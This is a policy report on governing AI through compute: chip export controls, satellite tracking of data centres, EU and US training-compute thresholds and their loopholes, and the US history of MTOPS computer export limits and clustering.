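# Regulating Large AI Training Runs While Capability Spreads Through Cheap Software

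## Concentrated inputs, cheap software and the basics of export control

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through computing power, or "compute". It covers specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the very large training runs that need both. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and governments have also attached legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. These measures depend on hardware that is scarce and hard to hide. But AI systems also become more capable through software, which anyone can copy. Governments had a similar difficulty when they tried to control encryption, fast computers and hacking tools. These technologies are dual-use, meaning they have civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones.

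Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much an outsider can learn about hardware. The research group Epoch AI tracks the site in satellite images, and *Huawei Horinger* (2026) explains the group's reasoning building by building. In March 2026 a crane still stood over Building 4 and no vapour rose from its cooling towers. In May, coloured smears in the image indicated that some of the tower fans were turning, and cars were parked in front, so Epoch AI concluded that the building was running. After another building started up in August, the group put the whole site at 81,000 H100-equivalents (one unit is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip), 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion. It expected the site to pass 100,000 H100-equivalents before the end of the year.

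The program mini-swe-agent is an agent scaffold, which is software that calls a model repeatedly, keeps state and gives the model tools so that it can carry out long tasks. Its page on PyPI, the main public repository for Python code, lists a 59.1-kilobyte download with a core of about 100 lines. The scaffold sends a task to the model, the model replies with a command for the computer's command line, and the scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back for the next step. It works with practically any model. According to SWE-bench, the project behind a set of 500 software-repair tasks, the scaffold solved 65% of them in July 2025 and later solved 74% using Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

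Regulators have no equivalent of the satellite image for detecting that download. The scaffold still needs a model, and the model needs chips. But two groups with the same chips and model can end up with systems of quite different ability depending on the scaffold, and counting chips won't reveal the difference.

### How developers make and use a model

A modern AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the code that applies them. In pre-training, the model processes enormous quantities of text and other data, predicting each next fragment, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (one FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part). In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model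 on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks score well. In deployment, the developer or a customer runs copies of the finished model, and each use is called inference. Ordinary software surrounds the running model, such as the user interface, access controls, search tools and scaffolds.

These stages differ greatly in cost. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, though new reasoning methods have since made it worthwhile to spend more on post-training. Deployment is expensive in total, although each copy is cheap to run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that 90%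 of its workload was inference, but estimates that a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips. The surrounding software costs little beyond its developers' time.

This sequence of stages leaves out the cost of finding out what to train. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with what they spent on the runs that produced released models. The final runs took 9.6% of that total at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both much smaller Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. If exploration costs more than the final runs, a company that can see what worked for the leaders might skip much of it and reach a similar result for a fraction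 of the price.

The evidence for that last step is thin. A follower that skips experiments should spend a higher share on final runs. MiniMax does but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% once Denain and Wu leave out its Hailuo models. They also measured spending in dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, in all three cases, a rule that covers only the final run would miss most of the spending.

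### The case for regulating compute

Sastry and colleagues begin with the importance of compute. The compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months, a 350-million-fold rise over 13 years. Performance per dollar of chips doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers got much of the growth by spending more and connecting more chips in larger clusters. They then identify four properties that make compute a practical target for regulation: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few firms supply it.

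Large AI data centers can be detected mostly by their heat and electricity use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that the chillers that keep the chips from overheating are hard to hide, and that their size indicates a site's power capacity. A site drawing one gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a million American homes. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and the sites it followed took between one and 3.6 years of construction to reach a gigawatt. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site's computing capacity rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026.

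Sastry and colleagues point out that a developer could hide a data centre from satellites by putting it underground or inside another industrial plant, and that images of a building full of chips do not reveal which computations the chips perform. A regulator would need the owner's records to find that out, which raises privacy problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats imagery as one of several methods for checking compliance with future AI agreements.

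Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Two users also cannot use the same processing time. Outsiders can already do a fair amount of the counting. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses, in the third quarter of 2026.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on very few firms. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. Chip design has more competition. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data, puts Nvidia's share of total AI chip compute at over 60%, with Google and Amazon holding most of the rest. Sastry and colleagues had earlier reported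 an Nvidia share above 90%, but they counted only data-centre graphics processors, so comparing the two figures does not show a decline.

Most industries face rules on the finished product, but Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating AI at the training stage because a regulator cannot find every copy of a model in use. A copy can run on modest hardware and can be stolen, and some harms spread well beyond the place where the model runs, as when someone uses it to design a pathogen and shares the design. The large training run is the last point at which the activity is big enough to see. This argument holds only while dangerous ability requires a large run, and their paper lists better algorithms, narrow models that are dangerous despite using little compute, and inexpensive later changes to a model's behaviour among its limitations.

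### What changes when the item is a file

Data, algorithms and trained models lack the physical properties that make chips governable. Anyone who has downloaded a file can copy and share it at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem". Patents, contracts and criminal law slow copying, but they work badly across borders and restrain law-abiding people most.

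A trained model is a file and, like other software, is cheap to copy, even though the training run may cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Recipients still need chips to run the model, so hardware controls limit how many copies they can operate at once, but they don't have to pay for the training.

Leakage occurs when a controlled item, or an equivalent capability, reaches those the government meant to keep it from. It works differently for chips and software. Smuggling a second thousand chips costs as much and is as risky as smuggling the first, but copies of one leaked file can supply every later user.

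### The parts of an export-control system

An export-control system starts from a control list, which identifies items by technical specification. An exporter of a listed item may need an export licence, which is government permission to send the item to a foreign country or person. The requirement depends on both the item and its destination. Most trade needs no licence application. An older edition of the American rules, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations*, describes the share that needs one as "a relatively small percentage". Catch-all controls also cover some unlisted items when they are going to a weapons programme or to military users in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

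The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the American rules for dual-use items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, issues them, according to the bureau's *Part 730*. Its *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include any shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner", so emailing a controlled file abroad counts. The definition also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which is known as a deemed export. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A laboratory in California that shows controlled source code to a visiting foreign engineer may therefore need a licence, even if the code never leaves the building. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a machine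 runs, and the bureau's *Deemed exports* adds that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents.

Control lists work less well for software than for machines. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes two tests that are hard to apply to AI. Software is controlled if a list names it or if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item. Technical information is controlled only if it is "required" for that item to reach its controlled performance. A general-purpose learning algorithm will usually fail the second test because it serves many other purposes, and software in the public domain is generally exempt. Enforcement is also difficult because files do not pass through customs, so the authorities depend on audits and digital forensics. Brockmann notes that some companies and researchers may not know they are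 exporters.

Countries coordinate their export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996. Its *About Us* page lists 42 participating states, including Russia but not China. The members agree common lists of munitions and dual-use goods by consensus, so a single government can block a change. Each member then applies the lists through its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes the body as a voluntary association with no treaty and no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. Members can therefore differ in how strictly they apply a new entry on the list.

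The last term is foreign availability, the supply of an equivalent item from countries that do not apply the control. Under the formal US test, in Part 768 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, the item must be available in fact, from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and of comparable quality. For chips, the argument is usually about quantity and quality. For software, the quantity condition hardly matters, because one good foreign copy on a public server can supply everyone.

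### Four questions, and the value of delay

Four questions apply to every control in this history: what did the government control, how did it enforce the control, how did the item leak, and what policy followed? The first case is COCOM, the Western committee that restricted trade with the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Galeev and Sastry answer most of these questions about COCOM in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

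COCOM controlled strategic goods, especially computing equipment, and in its early years even typewriters. No treaty bound its 17 members, which enforced the lists themselves, and only the United States controlled re-exports. Buyers evaded the controls by routing goods through third countries and making false statements about the end user. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with restricted computer controls for machinery. The Norwegian paperwork described them as spare parts for a civilian plant, while the Japanese ministry registered them as older models that were not on the list. Soviet submarines became quieter as a result. The United States sanctioned the Norwegian supplier and banned Toshiba imports, a reaction that no other evasion provoked. When the Cold War ended, the members dissolved COCOM, and the Wassenaar Arrangement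 replaced it.

Galeev and Sastry nevertheless write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", though they later allow that the results may have been mixed. They attribute this partly to Soviet disorganisation, since a truck factory, a military plant and the state tourism company might all chase the same IBM computer through different agencies. That is a reason for caution in applying their verdict elsewhere, and they expect China to allocate what it obtains rather better.

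Whether a leaky export control has failed depends on its aim. One smuggled machine defeats a control meant to keep a rival from ever obtaining the item, but if the aim is to keep the rival some years behind, success depends on how much gets through and when. Horinger reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, about the size of the world's largest site two years earlier on Epoch AI's figures. Alibaba's larger site at Zhangbei reached 130,000 in January 2026, eleven to sixteen months after the world's largest site passed that size. A policy of delay tries to produce gaps like these, though they could have other causes besides export controls.

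One of Huawei's main shortages is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if ten times the usable memory that Chinese suppliers will provide in 2028 were smuggled in, Huawei would still make only roughly 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Allowing more chip exports could matter more than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than the country could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

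The spread of software is harder to delay than the spread of physical goods. Keeping a model's weights or a hacking tool secret can work for a while, and defenders can use that time to fix the weaknesses it would exploit. Once the file is public, anyone with suitable hardware can use it as soon as it downloads.

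## How training-compute thresholds work and what they count

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a presumption of risk applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and California and New York have both chosen 10^26. A developer has to estimate the number of operations in a training run, often before the run starts, to know whether the model falls under such a rule.

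### Estimating a training run

The usual estimate for a language model is C = 6ND, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes during training. The computer performs about six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

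For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. If post-training then adds 20% more compute, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

A developer can also work out training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak that the run achieves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out this method. They are not binding but explain how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. One of their worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. At 989 trillion operations a second and 50% use, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes 5.6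 million H100-hours, or a little over three weeks on a cluster of 10,000 H100s. Huawei's Horinger site would need about three days if it were used for nothing else.

The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute, provided that the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A model honestly estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold, could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

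### The thresholds in law

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission, the Act reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to this class. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross this threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

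Fine-tuning by the same company adds to the total, because the Commission treats everything from the start of the large pre-training run onwards as part of one model's lifecycle. In the example above, the developer would have to notify the Commission as soon as it could foresee the extra 20%. A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. Providers of models above it have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

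A company can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts, that its model will not match the most advanced models. It cannot argue that safeguards make a highly capable model harmless, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Because "most advanced" means the leading models at the time, an argument that fails for a new model might succeed for a similar one two years later.

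The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This allows it to cover models that the FLOP count misses, but only if someone notices them first. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

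American thresholds are ten times higher than the EU's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer carries out. The statute has no separate rule for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

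New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined the 10^26 threshold with a compute cost of more than $100 million. Unusually, it also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the revenue test. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

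The 10^26 threshold goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report training runs above that threshold to the federal government, along with how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. In an article written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI notes that the order counted compute used for pre-training and post-training but not for generating synthetic data. The order had no separate threshold for distilled models.

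### When another company modifies the model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

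The Commission chose a relative test because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on it. In the formula 6ND, N stays the same when a company fine-tunes an existing model, so a third of the original compute means about a third of the original tokens. For the model with 100 billion parameters, the threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes this model on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, trains on 300 million tokens. That takes 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 100 hours on one H100, and the threshold is almost 17,000 times higher.

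The European Commission concedes that few modifications reach a third today and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". In its *General FAQ*, it likewise expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A company that reaches the threshold by modifying a general-purpose model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company takes on the full set of duties for it.

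The test can put identical models in different legal positions. If the developer in the example does the post-training itself, using 20% as much compute as the original training, the total passes 10^25 and the presumption applies. If an unrelated company does the same work, it has used only a fifth of the original compute, so it will not normally become a provider. The original developer's total stays at 9 × 10^24.

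Training with a fifth of the original compute can also improve a model a great deal. Epoch AI cites R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 10% on a 2024 American mathematics competition at the start of its reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model. If another company had done this, it would have stayed below the Commission's one-third threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still find a significant change in capability, but the company would have had little reason to come forward.

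### What the count leaves out

The legal totals all count every operation equally. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, and more pre-training fairly reliably produced a better model. Post-training for reasoning has weakened the link between training compute and capability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48%, while OpenAI's o1 scored 77% at its high setting. Epoch AI estimates that the added training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same amount of compute for further pre-training would have changed the score very little.

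The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and because o1 also reasons for longer before it answers, so training does not explain the whole gain. R1-Zero is better evidence because its two scores come from the start and end of one training process. Epoch AI found that companies were increasing their compute for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. As reasoning training takes up a larger share of compute, two models with the same total training compute can differ more in ability.

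Distillation allows a developer to move compute out of the count. A small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the European Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher. An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% of the compute. Meta used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, in the same way to train the smaller ones. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of Behemoth's training compute is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, none of which counts towards the smaller models' totals in the EU.

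There is a reasonable case for excluding the teacher's compute. One teacher can train many students, and counting its full total toward each one could put even a very weak student above the threshold. But if none of the teacher's compute counts, a student can come close to the frontier while its own total stays far below 10^25.

The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning model-generated training material that the developer has not published. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six, so if the generating model is the same size as the model being trained, generating the 100 answers takes more than three times as much compute as training on the ten. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, Epoch AI estimates that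 synthetic data came to about 25% of the pre-training budget.

The same guidelines exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may not be able to tell it from other public data. A company could therefore lower its compute total by publishing the data it generated. Newer ways of using models to produce training data are also harder to classify. The Chinese company Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and developers use models to filter and rewrite human-written data.

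The EU count also excludes reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Training one can involve generating and grading millions of answers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The European Commission also leaves out exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. This excludes much of the spending that Denain and Wu found outside the final training runs. The count covers only training, so it misses any capability that tools, scaffolds and longer reasoning add once the model is in use.

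Regulators could account for more efficient pre-training by periodically lowering the threshold, but they cannot correct these omissions that way because the size of the error differs from one model to the next. A wider definition would bring its own problems. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that every definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply but escape the intended count.

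### How the European line has aged

When the EU negotiated the AI Act in 2023, very few models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI has since identified 33, in a list that runs to mid-2025, and could not rule out 22 more. The list includes GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, and xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. Many of the compute figures are rough. Where developers published too little, Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in tests on models with known totals. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP must be higher by now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

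Before the duties applied, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a July report for the regulatory news service MLex. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation.

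The study by Erben and colleagues, one of six on model classification that the Joint Research Centre commissioned from outside experts, does not represent the Commission's position. It recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that it captures the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute. But regulators can examine only a limited number of models, and society may learn to cope with abilities that were once dangerous, which are both reasons to raise it.

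Epoch AI's list allows a rough check on the recommendation. It gives a compute figure for 25 of the 33 models, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, exceed 10^26. Even if all eight models without a figure did too, the total would be ten, the bottom of the range the study recommended. So 10^26 was a high threshold in mid-2025, though developers have trained larger models since. The study also suggests tying the threshold to the frontier, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the largest known run. If Grok-3 was the largest, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25.

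By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the 10^25 threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens more models looked likely to cross the threshold within months. The Council and the Parliament amended the AI Act on 29 May. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the amendments as a response to problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The 10^25 threshold appears to have still been in place in early December 2026, four months after enforcement began.

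### The argument over a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, but should not use it alone to decide what safety measures a developer must take. This is the main defence of thresholds, and it does not require compute to be an accurate measure of danger. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study. Erben and colleagues add that a developer knows a model's training compute before deployment, that outsiders can check the figure against records of chip use, and that it rises with cost, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. They consider the other available measures worse on these counts.

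Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the opposing case in July 2024 in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker pointed out that smaller models kept overtaking larger ones and argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast to support a fixed threshold. If regulators did use compute, Hooker wanted a threshold that was adjusted as the field changed and combined with other measures of risk. OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months after the paper came out, and developments since then have largely supported the criticism of fixed thresholds.

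It has done less to weaken the case for using a threshold as a filter. A filter can catch too many unremarkable models or miss a dangerous one. The first mistake has drawn the most complaints in Europe, but it is fairly easy to correct through rebuttal or a higher threshold. Missing a dangerous model is worse. A distilled or heavily post-trained model below the threshold triggers no notification, so the regulator has to find it by testing models that nobody was obliged to report. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce unnecessary notifications but make regulators rely more on such testing.

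### A proposed treaty with a separate limit on post-training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, has proposed much lower thresholds. Its technical governance team drafted a treaty under which countries would stop work towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) lists the treaty's three limits in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Developers would have to declare any training run above 10^22 FLOP, obtain approval and accept oversight. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

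MIRI's limit on post-training is a fixed amount of compute, whereas the Commission's test for modifiers is a fraction of the compute used to train the original model. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download. Under the Commission's one-third test, another company could use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify it before becoming a provider. MIRI's limit is over 100 times lower. For small models, MIRI's limit is much looser in proportion. A developer that had pre-trained a model with 10^23 FLOP could use the same amount again on post-training.

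Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in MIRI's governance programme who writes in a personal capacity, asked whether limits on training would become pointless if models reasoned for longer when used. The gains from longer reasoning level off, and models trained with more compute still score higher for the same amount of reasoning, so Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the limits remain useful. Ruiloba Portilla is more concerned that developers may use long reasoning to generate training data for a better model of similar size. The evidence that they are doing so is circumstantial, but the cost of running one set of benchmarks has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year, and the cost of generating such data falls with it.

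Lower limits would be much harder to enforce. Under the assumptions in the Commission's worked example, 10^22 FLOP takes about 5,600 hours on one H100, so 100 chips could reach the reporting threshold in about 56 hours. Satellite images of cooling towers would not reveal a cluster of that size, so inspectors would have to track chips in small batches or rely on the records of the companies that rent them out.

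## Earlier limits on computer performance and the effect of clustering

The United States had a legal threshold for computing power long before governments applied one to AI. From 1991 to 2006, it used a computer's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide whether an exporter needed a licence. It wanted to keep fast machines away from countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons, submarines or aircraft. Officials repeatedly raised the limit as ordinary computers caught up with it, and in January 2001 the Clinton administration concluded that it could no longer control computer hardware effectively.

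### Speed limits by country and buyer

The manufacturer calculated a machine's MTOPS rating from its design, using a fixed formula. A higher rating meant more raw speed in principle, but it did not show how fast a machine would run a particular program, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The formula relied heavily on the processor's clock rate and left out factors such as the time needed to fetch data from memory. Experts who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

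The early limits were very low. The 1992 limit was 195 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's Congressional Research Service report, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). President Clinton complained in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995) that nearly every computer more powerful than a basic desktop had needed a licence when he took office. The reform he announced took effect in January 1996 and sorted countries into four tiers.

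Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered much of Latin America, Africa and Asia, and exporters needed a licence for machines above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but the limit for military buyers and weapons programmes was 2,000. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, faced a virtual embargo.

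The two limits in tier 3 worked only if someone could tell a civilian buyer from a military one. The 1996 rules left that judgment to exporters, who often lacked the necessary information, especially in China. Within two years, 17 computers had illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and the computer was returned to the United States in November 1997.

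That month Congress tightened the rules. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The law also required officials to check the machines after delivery. On these visits, officials could confirm that a computer was in the right building but not what it was calculating. China allowed no visits until 1998, and in January 2002 more than 700 checks there were still outstanding.

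GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 4,092 high-performance computers, including processor upgrades, that the government approved for tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999. China received 1,924 of these. Only 141 of the 4,092, or 3.4%, needed a licence because of the buyer or the intended use. That figure excludes machines above 7,000 MTOPS, which needed a licence regardless of the buyer, so it measures how often the check on the buyer had any effect. India accounted for 79 of the 141 and China for 48, although China had 17 times as many approvals as India. The difficulty of identifying military buyers in China may explain part of that gap.

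### How clustering works

A buyer could also get a fast computer by connecting ordinary ones into a cluster that works on one problem. The builder links the computers with network cards and switches, which many countries manufacture, and installs software that lets them operate as one system. Much of this software, including the Linux operating system, was free to download. A programmer then divides the calculation among the computers. In a weather forecast, for example, each computer can handle one region and exchange results with those handling neighbouring regions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, estimated in February 2000 that clustering added only 10% to 30% to the cost of the computers.

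Suppose a laboratory in a tier 3 country bought 25 computers in the autumn of 2000, each rated at 2,800 MTOPS. That speed was ordinary, since the fastest mass-market processor already reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The limit was 28,000 MTOPS, so none of the computers needed a licence on account of its speed. But their ratings add up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit.

The sum overstates what the cluster can do, because the computers spend time distributing tasks and waiting for each other's results. Livermore found that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. If that is a fair measure of the loss, the laboratory would need about 30 of its computers, rather than ten, to match a purpose-built machine at the limit. It could still buy the extra 20 without a licence.

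According to GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000), an advisory committee told the Commerce Department in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The 28,000 MTOPS limit was therefore already out of date when the president announced it 15 months later. GAO included a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India. Another Indian facility, on the American list of buyers that might divert goods to weapons programmes, was advertising a system made of workstations and commercial networking equipment.

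Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. A large computing centre has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between machines, disks and archives. Manufacturers of high-performance computers supplied software for this, but the owner of a home-made cluster had to do the work by hand. Livermore expected this work to be less of a problem in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. Clusters were also unsuitable for problems that could not be divided, and for some battlefield uses that needed an answer very quickly.

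The Commerce Department's advisory committee considered three replacements for MTOPS. Counting processors would have been simpler, but experts could not agree on what counted as one. A measure based on power use and the size of the computer's case gave different results for equally fast machines. The committee also looked at Linpack, a standard speed test, but a machine's score changed with its operating system, which the exporter might not know. All three rated one computer at a time, so none solved the problem of clusters. Controlling network equipment also looked unpromising because the equipment was cheap and available worldwide.

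### Raising the limit

The government mostly set new limits by looking at which machines were about to reach the market. The table lists the limits for tier 3 countries by the date each was announced, except the first, which is listed by the date it took effect.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | A study expected machines of up to 7,000 to be uncontrollable by 1997 |
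| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Intel machines with eight and four processors, expected in mid-2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Mass-market processors expected within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-processor machines of 26,000, expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Computers that relatively unskilled people could network |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, expected in early 2002 |

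The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years. A buyer could reach the 2001 limit with 32 Pentium III processors, according to the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001).

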